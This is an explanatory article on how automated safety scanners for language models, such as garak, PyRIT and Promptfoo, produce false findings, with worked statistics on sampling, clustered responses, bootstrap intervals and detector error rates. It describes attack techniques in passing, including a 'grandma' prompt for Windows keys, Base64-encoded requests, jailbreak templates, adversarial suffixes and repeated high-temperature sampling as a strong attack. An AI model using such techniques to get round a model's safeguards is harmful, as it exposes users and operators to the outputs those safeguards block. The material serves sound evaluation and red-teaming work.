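# False discoveries in automated safety scans of language models

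## What a safety scanner does and how a reported failure can be false

A safety scanner is a program that tests a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It sends the model many adversarial prompts, which are designed to make it produce slurs, write malicious software, leak private data or break its operator's rules. The scanner then scores the replies automatically and lists the tests the model failed. Developers run these scans while building a product, and independent evaluators run them to assess one.

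A large scan produces tens of thousands of replies. Hardly anyone reads them all, so the list of failures depends on automatic scoring, and some of the listed failures are false. The scoring program may have misread a harmless answer, or the model may have failed more often in this scan than it usually does. False entries waste engineers' time on investigating, and sometimes trying to repair, weaknesses the model does not have. They also make the true entries easier to dismiss. The same problem arises in genetics, where one experiment can test thousands of genes at once, and statisticians have developed several corrections for it. Applying those corrections to a scan requires knowing what the scanner counts.

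### One prompt through garak

NVIDIA maintains a free scanner called garak, short for Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit. ("Red-teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues introduced the tool in *garak* (2024) and modelled it on Nmap, a program that maps a computer network by sending out packets and analysing the replies.

The basic unit of a garak scan is the probe, a set of prompts designed to provoke one kind of failure. For example, garak's configuration guide mentions a probe named grandma.Win10, which asks the model for a Windows 10 product key. The scanner sends such a prompt five times, because a language model's output is partly random and the model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Each text the model returns is called a response.

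A detector then examines every response. garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* defines detectors as components that look for a single failure mode, and each probe lists the detectors that suit it. The main detector for the Windows probe is productkey.Win5x5, named after the five groups of five characters in a Windows key. Other detectors search for telltale words or use a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise, for example, toxic language. The detector gives each response a score between 0 and 1. Under the default rule in garak's *Scan evaluation*, a response that scores 0.5 or higher counts as a hit.

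If four of the five responses are refusals and the other contains a string in the format of a product key, the scanner records one hit in five. It repeats this process for any other prompts in the probe and pools the results. The attack success rate is the share of scored responses that are hits. According to garak's *Reporting*, the scanner reports failures by probe-detector pair, with one entry for each pair. The output also includes a "hit log" of all flagged exchanges, a confidence interval for the rate if the pair has at least 30 responses, and a grade from 1 to 5.

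garak's *Reading the results* describes the output of a real 2023 scan of GPT-2, an early language model. The probe tried to elicit profanity and collected 20 responses. A detector with a list of profanities that refer to animals flagged none of them, so its result was PASS, with 20 of 20 responses passing. A second detector, with a list of profanities about mental disability, matched three responses, so its result was FAIL, with 17 of 20 passing and a failure rate of 15%. Both results describe the same 20 responses, so they are not independent evidence about the model.

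The scanner garak marks a probe-detector pair as FAIL if even one response is a hit, whether the pair has 20 responses or a thousand.

### Defaults and size

Version 0.18.0 of garak has more than 190 probes. By default, the scanner collects five responses per prompt, uses a threshold of 0.5 and runs only each probe's primary detector. It also sets a "soft" cap of 256 prompts for probes that can adjust their own size, though not every probe complies. A probe at the cap yields 1,280 responses for its probe-detector pair. Garak's guide to faster runs estimates that a default scan makes 80,000 requests or more. It recommends at least two responses per prompt because a single response can miss intermittent behaviour. NVIDIA's *Configuration Schema*, which documents the scanner as part of a larger NVIDIA platform, lists the same defaults for responses and threshold, and advises collecting more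 responses for statistical confidence.

These settings affect the results as well as the running time. Halving the number of prompts makes the rate for every pair noisier, and switching on the additional detectors increases the number of pairs without the model generating any more text.

### PyRIT and Promptfoo

Microsoft's PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) is also open source and follows the same sequence of prompt, response and automatic verdict. *PyRIT Scanner* describes a scan as combining a target, a configuration and a "scenario", which bundles attack techniques, datasets of harmful objectives and a scoring method. One scenario imitates garak's probe for encoded text, in which the attacker encodes a slur or a piece of code in a scheme such as Base64 and asks the model to decode it.

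The default samples are much smaller than garak's. In Microsoft's *Scenarios*, the general red-teaming scenario offers 25 techniques but draws at most four objectives from its dataset. With four objectives and one verdict for each, a technique's success rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Most scenarios also send each objective in its plain form as a baseline. If the plain request succeeds as often as the disguised one, the disguise did not raise the success rate.

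Promptfoo, another scanner, uses models to generate many of its tests. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins, each a trained model that writes attacks on one type of weakness, and the user sets how many tests each plugin writes. Strategies then repackage those tests, for example as jailbreaks or in other languages, and by default Promptfoo keeps both the originals and the new versions. A language model, gpt-5 unless the user picks another, grades each output as a pass or a fail. Promptfoo's *Preventing False Positives* attributes most grading errors to the grader having too little information about the application under test. The company uses "false positive" for mistakes in either direction, although in statistics the term usually covers only harmless responses that the detector flags.

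### Where false findings come from

Sampling variation would produce false findings even if every detector were perfect. If a model gives a bad answer to 5% of a probe's prompts, and the operator has decided that 5% is tolerable, a scan of 20 responses will contain one bad answer on average. But by chance, about 7.5% of such scans will contain three or more, and the report will then show a failure rate of 15% or worse, like the GPT-2 line above. About 36% of scans will contain none, and the line will read PASS. More responses reduce this error, provided that they come from enough different prompts, because five answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other and carry less information than answers to five prompts.

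Detector mistakes do not shrink in this way. In the grandma probe, a program that only checks a key's format cannot distinguish a working key from a random string the model made up. Derczynski and colleagues describe detectors that search for phrases such as "Developer Mode" as a sign that a jailbreak worked. A plain word match would also flag a model that wrote "I have no Developer Mode and cannot help". Graders built on language models avoid some of these errors but make others. Song (2026) describes in *Scoring Scorers* how PyRIT began with word matching, which counted the word "Sorry" as a refusal, and moved to model judges. The judges sometimes flagged replies as harmful when they were off-topic or merely sounded dangerous, and they missed some harmful content that came with disclaimers and polite wording.

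Suppose a detector wrongly flags 4% of harmless responses. A perfectly safe model will then show about 40 hits in 1,000 responses and about 400 in 10,000. Collecting more data gives a more precise estimate of the 4% error rate but doesn't lower it. If one hit means FAIL, even a detector that wrongly flags only one harmless response in 1,000 has a 72% chance of failing a pair with 1,280 harmless responses, assuming independent errors.

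Measures that count the best of several attempts amplify the mistakes further. Besides the attack success rate, garak reports hit@5, the share of prompts for which at least one of the five responses was a hit. This measure is useful because an attacker can keep trying until a jailbreak works. But it also makes a false hit more likely, because the detector judges five responses per prompt. If its errors are independent, a 4% error rate per response becomes 18% per prompt. If it makes the same error on similar responses, the rate per prompt lies between 4% and 18%. PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, which are conversations that push the model step by step, have a related weakness. As Song notes, a verdict of "True" ends the attack at once. A mistaken "True" therefore records a success and also prevents the later turns that might have cast doubt on it.

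The last source of false findings is selection, which here means focusing on the worst of many results. Suppose the 5% model is tested on 200 pairs with 20 responses each, all with the same true failure rate of 5%. On average, 15 of the pairs will show a rate of 15% or more. If the pairs are independent, there is a 96% chance that the worst of them shows at least 20%, four times its true rate. A reader who starts with the worst results therefore sees mainly pairs that did badly by chance. The HTML report that Derczynski and colleagues describe makes this easy to do because it lists the probes with the highest failure rates first. The command-line reference for garak from October 2026 lists settings for the hit threshold, the number of responses and the confidence intervals, but none that corrects for the number of tests.

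In practice the three sources combine. A pair reaches the top of the list most easily when its detector is too sensitive and the sample happens to be bad, and a reader cannot tell from the attack success rate alone how much each contributed.

### Why the rates do not share a scale

Sorting pairs by failure rate can also mislead, because comparisons between different probes have no meaning. In garak's *FAQ*, the developers answer "No" to the question of whether the results have scientific validity, because the scores have no normalised scale. A higher pass rate is better than a lower one only on the same probe. A 10% failure rate on a probe with mild prompts and a strict word list may be worse than a 40% rate on one with extreme prompts and an over-sensitive classifier.

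garak's *Calibration* explains how the scanner can express each pass rate as a Z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the model lies above or below the average of a group of recent models on the same pair of probe and detector. This puts the pairs on a common scale, but the scale is relative, so a model can beat the average on a probe that nearly every model fails. A poor Z-score can also come from an unlucky sample. Rates from different tools are even harder to compare. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* explains that any such rate depends on the number of attempts allowed, the choice of prompts, and the judge.

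Derczynski and colleagues present the tool as an aid to exploration and one part of an assessment by people, and they call it pointless to treat its results as a benchmark. A few false failures do little harm in exploration. They do more harm when someone uses the scan results to block a release or to tell a customer that a model has 19 vulnerabilities.

### The statistical vocabulary

Such decisions need a common scale for the strength of the evidence for each failure. Statisticians begin with a null hypothesis, the statement that there is nothing to report. For a probe-detector pair, the null hypothesis can be that the true hit rate is no higher than a benchmark, such as the failure rate the operator tolerates or the rate at which the detector flags harmless responses. Choosing that benchmark is partly a policy decision. Derczynski and colleagues even argue that a model without a policy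 has no failure modes, since nobody has said what it must not do.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. For three hits in 20 responses and a benchmark of 5%, it is 7.5%, as in the example above. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the finding is false, and this mistake matters in a scan with many tests.

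Imagine a scan of 100 pairs in which 20 have a real failure, meaning that their null hypothesis is false. The analyst reports every pair with a p-value of 5% or less. A typical outcome might look like this:

| | Reported as a failure | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real failure | 4 (false discoveries) | 76 | 80 |
| Real failure | 15 (true discoveries) | 5 (missed failures) | 20 |
| Total | 19 | 81 | 100 |

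A false discovery is a reported failure whose null hypothesis is true. Here there are four, because the test flagged, by chance, 5% of the 80 pairs without a real failure. The false discovery proportion is the share of a report's findings that are false. Here it is 4 out of 19, or 21%, even though the test errs on only 5% of pairs without a real failure. The proportion grows as real failures become rarer, and if a model has none, every finding is false.

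In a real scan, nobody knows which failures are real, so nobody can fill in the rows of this table. Statistical guarantees therefore describe how a procedure performs over many repetitions. The false discovery rate is the average false discovery proportion over these repetitions, counting a report with no findings as zero. A procedure that keeps the rate at 10% may still produce one report in which 25% of the findings are false and another in which none are.

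The family-wise error rate, a stricter measure, is the probability that a set of tests yields at least one false discovery, regardless of how many true ones it yields. If the 80 pairs without a failure are independent, this probability is 98%.

Power is the probability that a real failure is reported. In the table, 15 of the 20 real failures were reported, which suggests a power of about 75%. An analyst who requires smaller p-values will get fewer false discoveries but miss more real failures, unless the scan collects more responses. This tradeoff is difficult for a safety scan because a false alarm takes someone an afternoon to check, while a missed failure stays in the model when it goes to users.

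## Stating what a finding claims and testing one probe

When a scanner marks a probe-detector pair as FAIL, readers may take this to mean that the model can fail in this way, that it fails too often, that it has become worse since the last version, or that it is worse than other models. Each claim has its own null hypothesis and needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Evidence against the null hypothesis |
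|---|---|---|
| The failure can happen | The model never produces it | One genuine hit |
| It happens too often | The true hit rate is at or below the benchmark rate | More hits than the benchmark rate would plausibly produce |
| It got worse | The new version's true hit rate is no higher than the old version's | Many prompts on which only the new version fails, and few on which only the old one does |
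| This model is worse than others | Its true hit rate is no higher than theirs | A clearly higher rate on the same prompts, with equally accurate scoring and the same number of attempts |

The GPT-2 scan above, with three profanity matches in 20 responses, supports only the first claim, and only if the matches really are profanities. With a p-value of 7.5%, it does not establish a rate above 5%. It does not test the last two claims, which require results from another version or another model.

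### What one genuine hit proves

The claim that a model can fail in a particular way needs no statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the model never fails that way, and a single genuine case refutes it, so a p-value would add nothing. If a model has written working malware once, it can write malware, and an attacker needs only one success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this use of red teaming as a type of "existence proof", which produces valuable examples without measuring how common they are. The paper criticises the way researchers compare attack success rates, but exempts this kind of work.

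The hit must still be genuine, and since detectors also flag some harmless responses, someone has to read the response or try the product key. This takes a few minutes for a handful of hits, but it also requires a rule for what counts as a failure. A working key is easy to classify, but stereotyping and hate speech are harder, and Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teaming studies seldom define the undesirable behaviour precisely. Without a precise definition, two careful readers can disagree about whether a hit is genuine because each is correctly applying a different standard.

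The objection fails for the other three claims because they concern rates, and one case is very weak evidence about a rate. One hit in 20 independent responses is compatible with true hit rates of both 0.1% and 24%. It cannot show that the model fails more often than the operator tolerates, or that an update made the model worse, since the old version may have failed just as often.

No number of harmless responses can prove that a failure is impossible. A model with a true hit rate of 3% has a 5% chance of producing no hits in 100 independent responses, in which case its line will read PASS. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts on the same model has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

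### Testing a rate against a benchmark

Suppose a probe contains 100 different prompts, the scanner collects one response to each, and the detector flags 10 responses. The analyst has to fix the benchmark rate, here 5%, before looking at the results, because otherwise they could pick a benchmark that gives the conclusion they want. The same 10 flagged responses give a p-value of 0.007 with a benchmark of 4% and 0.28 with a benchmark of 8%.

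The exact binomial test asks how often a model with a true hit rate of 5% would produce 10 or more hits in 100 independent responses. The probability of exactly *x* hits is

C(100, *x*) × 0.05^*x* × 0.95^(100 − *x*),

where C(100, *x*) is the number of ways to choose which *x* of the 100 responses are the hits. This comes to 1.67% for 10 hits, 0.72% for 11, 0.28% for 12 and 0.15% for all larger numbers together. The sum is 2.8%, so p = 0.028. The null hypothesis also covers rates below 5%, but those would make 10 hits even rarer, so the calculation uses the least favourable case. The function `binomtest` in SciPy, a Python library, does the sum in one line.

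Nine hits would have given p = 0.063, so an analyst who reports p-values of 0.05 or less needs at least 10 hits, twice the number the benchmark predicts. The test has limited power with a sample this size. The scan reaches 10 hits only 55% of the time if the true hit rate is 10%, double the benchmark, and 94% of the time if it is 15%.

A confidence interval gives more information than a p-value because it shows which rates fit the data. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval contains every rate that a binomial test would not reject. For 10 hits in 100, it runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. Its lower end is just under the benchmark even though the p-value is below 0.05, because the interval allows a 2.5% error on each side and the test puts the whole 5% on one side. A one-sided 95% lower limit would be 5.5%. Reports should state whether they use one-sided or two-sided limits, since borderline findings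 depend on the choice.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) applies this interval to published safety research. With 75 successful attacks on 150 prompts, the 95% interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Commonly used sets of harmful prompts contain only 100 to 500 items, and researchers often use only part of a set, in one case 40 prompts. With 20 successes in 40, the interval would run from 34% to 66%. Beyer and colleagues add that the real uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation assumes that the model is deterministic and that attackers' prompts resemble those in the test set.

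Many statistical packages replace the binomial calculation with a normal approximation, which treats the number of hits as if it followed a bell curve. With few hits this gives p-values that are too small, because the bell curve is symmetrical and misses the long tail of high counts that occurs when the hit rate is low. For 10 hits in 100, the uncorrected approximation gives 0.011 instead of 0.028. For GPT-2's three hits in 20, it gives 0.020 instead of 0.075, which makes an unremarkable result look like a finding. If there are no hits, the usual normal interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, although 20 clean responses are compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. Safety scans often combine low rates with small samples, so the exact test is the better default.

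### Several responses to one prompt

The binomial test assumes independent responses. One response to each of 100 different prompts roughly meets this assumption. But garak sends each prompt five times by default, so 100 responses may come from only 20 prompts. Some prompts exploit a given model's weaknesses and succeed almost every time, while others never work. Responses to the same prompt therefore tend to have the same outcome, and statisticians call such data clustered.

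The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures how much the responses to one prompt resemble each other. When ρ = 0, a hit on one response doesn't change the chance of a hit on the next, and when ρ = 1, each prompt produces either all hits or none. If the overall hit rate is 10% and ρ = 0.5, a prompt that has just produced a hit has a 55% chance of producing another on the next response.

Clustering makes the measured hit rate less precise, and the design effect quantifies the loss. With *k* responses per prompt, it equals 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the number of independent responses that would carry the same information. For 20 prompts with five responses each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 100 responses therefore carry about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the confidence interval is about 1.7 times as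 wide as it would be without clustering.

This is enough to undo the finding above. Ten hits in 100 now provide about as much evidence as 3.3 hits in 33, so the p-value rises from 0.028 to 0.08 if we round 3.3 up, or to 0.23 if we round it down. In the extreme case, all 10 hits come from two prompts that failed all five times. The result is then two failing prompts in 20, for which p = 0.26.

The job site Indeed's engineering blog derives the same formula by splitting the variation in results into a part between prompts and a part within them. Extra responses to the same prompts reduce only the part within prompts. The next table shows how this affects the size of a scan if ρ = 0.5.

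| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Total responses | Equivalent independent responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 33 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 39 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 333 |

With 20 prompts and this correlation, even an unlimited number of responses would give no more information than 40 independent ones. NVIDIA's advice to collect more responses per prompt "for statistical confidence" therefore has limited benefit when prompts differ a lot, and works better when ρ is small. Indeed's estimates of ρ on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions, ranged from about 0 to 0.9, so it makes sense to calculate ρ from the scan's data instead of assuming a value.

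Different prompts can also resemble each other. Beyer and colleagues note that AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, consists largely of short prompts with a repetitive structure. If 50 prompts share one jailbreak template and differ only in the final request, a model that has learned to refuse the template will probably refuse all 50. To account for this, Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts that have similar numerical representations and estimate the groups' results jointly in a Bayesian model. On benchmarks of resistance to attack, their method reduced the mean absolute error by 4% to 73%. An analyst who doesn't use this method can at least treat each template as one cluster.

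### Randomness at temperature 0

Some teams try to remove the variation between responses by setting the model's temperature to 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at 0 the model should always choose the most likely one. In practice, the same input can still give different outputs. Indeed's post attributes this to differences in hardware, in how a server groups requests into batches, and in how the provider's interface behaves.

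How much variation remains at low temperature depends on the task. *Benchmaxxing Series*, a blog post on confidence intervals, reports a 2025 study by Cavalin and colleagues in which medium-sized models such as Llama-3.3-70B repeated their answer to a multiple-choice question 96 to 98% of the time at low temperature. A long free-text reply can diverge at many more points, so a scan is unlikely to be as consistent.

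A low temperature also makes repeated responses less informative. If nearly every repetition of a prompt gets the same verdict, ρ is close to 1. At ρ = 0.95, five responses to each of 20 prompts carry about as much information as 21 independent responses, so new prompts would be more useful than repetitions. Lowering the temperature does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts in the probe. If the product will run at a higher temperature, the scan also measures a configuration that users will never encounter.

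### The intervals that garak prints

garak's own confidence intervals come from the bootstrap, a method that uses the collected data as a stand-in for the population. The program draws a new sample of the same size from the results, with replacement, so that some results appear twice and others not at all. It calculates the attack success rate of that sample and repeats the procedure, by default 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the rates form the interval. According to garak's configuration guide, the method is on by default.

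Ten thousand repetitions are plenty. *Bootstrapping for Evaluation*, an online textbook chapter, recommends a number in the low thousands for intervals. It also explains that more resampling reduces the error from the random draws, but only more test data can reduce the error from having a small test set.

The unit that the program draws matters more. Drawing single responses treats the five answers to one prompt as independent, which makes the interval too narrow whenever ρ is above 0, whereas drawing whole prompts with all their responses accounts for the clustering. garak's documentation does not specify which method it uses, but a user can find out from the interval for a pair with a suitable pattern of hits. For example, if two of 20 prompts fail on all five responses and the rest never fail, drawing single responses gives an interval of roughly 5% to 16%, while drawing whole prompts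 gives roughly 0% to 25%. This comparison works only if garak has no accuracy figures for the detector, because it otherwise adjusts the interval for detector errors. Until someone checks, it is safer to read garak's intervals as a lower limit on the uncertainty.

Recalculating them by prompt takes little work, because the report file stores the outcome of every attempt. Indeed tested several versions of the bootstrap on simulated data with 200 inputs and five model runs per input. Drawing whole inputs produced 95% intervals that contained the true value 95.2% of the time. Drawing inputs and then drawing again among each input's runs counted the variation between runs roughly twice, so the intervals were wider than necessary and contained the true value 98.9% of the time. Taking a majority vote over the five runs produced intervals that never contained the true value, because the accuracy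 of a majority vote differs from the accuracy of a single run.

A normal approximation based on each input's average did as well in the same simulation, at 94.7%. Miller (2024), whose guidance Indeed quotes, prefers such formulas and considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the measure is complicated. But the simulated model was 70% accurate, far above the low rates that make small samples hard to work with in a safety scan.

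The bootstrap can understate uncertainty when hits are rare. If none of 30 responses is a hit, every resample also contains no hits, so the interval before any detector correction runs from 0% to 0%. The exact interval for 30 independent responses runs from 0% to 11.6%. garak's minimum of 30 responses per interval does not prevent a zero-width interval, and six prompts with five responses each are enough to meet that minimum.

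Intervals within one report may also account for different sources of error. If garak has figures for a detector's accuracy, the interval allows for detector errors as well as sampling error; otherwise, it is calculated as if the detector were perfect. According to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, only some detectors have been evaluated on labelled data, so a narrow interval may come from a detector that nobody has checked.

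### Success in at least one of several tries

Garak reports hit@k to show how the hits are spread over the prompts, which the attack success rate does not show. Hit@k extends the hit@5 measure described earlier to any number of attempts *k* and averages the result over all prompts.

If a prompt has *n* responses and *c* of them are hits, the estimate for that prompt is

hit@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

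The fraction is the share of all possible selections of *k* responses that contain no hit. With one hit in five responses, hit@1 is 20%, hit@2 is 40%, and hit@5 is 100%. By default, garak prints hit@1 and the value for the full number of responses. It cannot estimate hit@10 from five responses.

Comparing hit@1 with hit@5 quickly shows whether hits are clustered in a few prompts. In the earlier example, 20 prompts with five responses each produced 10 hits, so hit@1 is 10%. Hit@5 is 50% if those hits came from 10 different prompts, but only 10% if they came from two prompts that failed every time. When hit@5 is barely above hit@1, the repeated responses have added almost no information, so the effective sample size is the number of prompts.

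A test of hit@5 needs a benchmark for five attempts. If the tolerated rate is 5% per response, the matching hit@5 is 23% when the attempts are independent and 5% when all five always agree. An analyst who compares a hit@5 of 20% with the single-response benchmark of 5% may therefore report a failure in a model that is within its limit.

### Has the model got worse?

To test whether a model has gotten worse, the analyst should give the old and new versions the same prompts and compare their results on each prompt. For example, the old version might produce 10 hits on 100 prompts and the new version 18, with one response per prompt.

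| | New version: hit | New version: no hit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version: hit | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Old version: no hit | 11 | 79 | 90 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The 86 prompts on which both versions had the same result do not help decide which is worse. Of the other 14, the new version alone failed 11 and the old version alone failed three. If the update changed nothing, each of these 14 was equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin toss. The probability of at least 11 heads in 14 tosses is 470 in 16,384, so p = 0.029. This is the exact form of McNemar's test.

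If we ignored the pairing and compared 10 in 100 with 18 in 100, Fisher's exact test, the usual choice for two separate groups, would give p = 0.076. The paired test is more sensitive here because each prompt serves as its own control. A prompt that is hard to resist tends to succeed against both versions, so it does not obscure the difference between them.

With five responses per prompt, the analyst can calculate each version's hit rate on each prompt, take the difference, and bootstrap the differences by resampling whole prompts. Indeed used this paired method to compare two ways of asking the same model a question, with five runs each. On 1,351 mathematics questions, the accuracy of Qwen 3 8B differed by 1.0 percentage point between the two, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 1.6. On 717 biology questions, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B differed by 0.6 points, but the interval ran from 2.9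 points in one direction to 1.8 in the other. A difference of about one point can therefore be real or meaningless, depending on the amount of data.

A small p-value shows that two scans differ by more than chance, but the model may not have caused the difference. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied technical details such as the template that formats the chat, the filter for unusual tokens and the numerical precision of the model. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across configurations that a competent researcher might choose. Without a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), it fell to 47%. A team that compares today's scan with a report from six months ago may be measuring changes in such settings or in the scanner. Rerunning the old model version alongside the new one, with identical settings, removes most of that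 doubt. Scanning the old version twice also shows how many prompts change their result when the model has not changed.

### When two success rates are comparable

The same paired test can check whether one model is worse than another, with the second model in place of the old version. A comparison with a group of models, such as garak's calibration set, also depends on which models are in the group. In either case the two rates have to measure the same thing, and Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for this. Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying quantities are worth comparing, and measurement validity requires that the reported rates measure those quantities accurately. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, which would be unfair no matter how many patients took part.

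This kind of error appears in published comparisons of jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study by Huang and colleagues, which reported that an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of prompts against Llama 2 13B Chat, while an established attack, GCG, succeeded on 31%. Generation Exploitation sampled 392 responses per prompt, across 49 sampling settings, and counted the prompt as a success if the most promising response was harmful. GCG got one response per prompt. The first figure is therefore close to hit@392, while the second is hit@1. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the gap alone cannot show which attack is better.

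To find out what the sampling settings contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models with the same 100 harmful prompts, collecting 49 responses per prompt under each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under almost all settings, with exceptions at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose markedly with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed on a given try, but more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

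They then took 160 prompts from another study and sent each one to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature, with no jailbreak. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that repeated sampling alone is a strong attack. A model tested with 10 responses per prompt will therefore look worse on hit@k than an identical model tested with five.

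Measurement can also fail because the prompts are not harmful. The same 160 prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, filed under adult content. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the 10 prompts in the political activities category would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be acceptable in two. A model that answers such questions will have a high attack success rate without being unsafe.

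A detector's error rates may also differ between models. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both give harmful responses to exactly half of the prompts, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It catches 76% of the first model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, for an expected attack success rate of 46%. For the second model, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, for an expected rate of 60%. The models are equally safe but appear to differ by 14 percentage points, and a larger scan would only make that difference look more certain. In practice, researchers who attacked Claude 2.1 found that their judges often mistook one of its characteristic safe replies for a harmful one, a mistake that was rare with other models.

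## Measuring how often the detectors are wrong

A detector can make two kinds of mistake: missing a genuine failure and flagging a harmless response. Sensitivity is the share of genuine failures that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Many papers give specificity instead of the false-positive rate; it is 100% minus that rate. Precision is the share of hits in the log that are genuine failures. It cannot be calculated from sensitivity and the false-positive rate alone, because it also depends on how often the model fails.

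### When failures are rare, most hits are false

Bayes' rule gives the precision:

precision = (failure rate × sensitivity) / (failure rate × sensitivity + (1 − failure rate) × false-positive rate).

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, a survey of automated penetration testing, apply the rule to a model that fails on 5% of attempts. Their detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%. In 1,000 responses, we would expect these counts:

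| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine failure | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 330 hits are genuine, a precision of 14%, and the 33% attack success rate is more than six times the true failure rate. The same detector would have 75% precision on a model that fails half the time. False hits therefore make up a larger share of the hit log as models get safer. Noumi and colleagues assumed the two error rates for illustration and did not measure them, so the example doesn't show how good any real detector is.

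Noumi and colleagues also calculate what happens if a second detector checks the 330 hits. If it has a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 10%, about 38 genuine hits and 28 false ones remain, and precision rises to 57%. About seven genuine hits are lost. This calculation assumes that the two detectors make independent mistakes. If the second detector repeats all of the first one's mistakes, it removes no false hits. Two differently worded prompts to the same judge model may produce nearly the same mistakes, so Noumi and colleagues recommend a second judge from another provider or one that looks at a different type of evidence.

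### Why more data and stricter tests do not help

Suppose an analyst assumes that a detector flags 5% of harmless responses, but the real figure is 20%. If a scan collects one response to each of 100 prompts from a perfectly safe model, it has about a 92% chance of producing 15 or more hits. At the assumed rate of 5%, the binomial test gives 15 hits a p-value of 0.00014. This false finding would pass even the Bonferroni correction, which is among the strictest and, for a scan of 300 pairs, accepts p-values up to 0.05/300, or about 0.00017.

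Corrections for multiple testing remove results that look bad by chance, but chance did not produce this result. The true hit rate is above 5%, so the test correctly rejects its null hypothesis. The analyst's mistake is concluding that the model caused the hits. Repeating the scan would not reveal this mistake, because two independent scans would both show 15 or more hits about 85% of the time. Collecting 1,000 responses instead of 100 would only make the p-value smaller.

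Real detectors can easily have a high false-positive rate. For example, garak's MitigationBypass detector records a hit whenever a response contains none of the refusal phrases on its list. The phrases come from ChatGPT refusals in the training data for Vicuna, an early open chatbot. The detector therefore also records a hit when a model refuses in different words or changes the subject.

The analyst needs a benchmark that allows for the detector's mistakes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red teaming, gives the formula:

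expected hit rate = sensitivity × true failure rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true failure rate).

If the operator tolerates a true failure rate of 5% and the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20%, a model at the limit will have a hit rate of 0.9 × 5% + 0.2 × 95% = 23.5%. The right benchmark is therefore 23.5%, and 15 hits in 100 are well below it. According to the chapter, the error rates can also differ between attacks. Adversarial suffixes, strings added to the end of a prompt, may confuse a model into producing text that judges mistake for harmful content. Social engineering tends to produce coherent answers that are easier to classify. A benchmark measured on one probe may therefore be wrong for another.

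### Replacing garak's detectors

In *When Scanners Lie* (2026), Erez, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research of Europe tested how much garak's results depend on its detectors. They ran version 0.13.2 of the scanner, with 25 attack categories, on Mistral-Small, Cohere's CommandA and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They scanned each model three times at temperature 0, with up to 100 prompts per category in each scan, and collected about 23,000 responses. Of garak's detectors, 82% follow fixed rules such as string matching, and the rest are models.

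The team then scored every response twice, once with garak's default detector and once with a judge built on the language model Grok-4.1. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in Misleading.

This result does not depend on knowing the correct answers, because if two detectors give opposite verdicts on a response, one of them is wrong. In Misleading, at least one of the two is therefore wrong on 48% or more of the responses.

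To find out which detector was more accurate, Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label the responses in the 22 categories without seeing the other verdicts. On average, the default detectors matched these labels 72% of the time and the Grok judge 89%. Judges built on GPT-4o and Phi-4 scored 85% and 82%. A majority vote of the three judges scored 88%, slightly below the best single judge. The results varied widely between categories:

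| Category | What the prompts attempt | Default detector | Grok-4.1 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Make the model support a false claim | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | Obtain malicious software | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Divergence | Make the model repeat a word until its output breaks down | 37.0% | 100.0% |
| Leak Replay | Make the model reproduce training text | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| AV Spam Scanning | Obtain test strings that antivirus and spam filters recognise | 100.0% | 97.8% |

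The default detectors beat the Grok judge in four of the 22 categories, including the last two in the table. Simple string matching is hard to improve on when a detector is looking for a known string.

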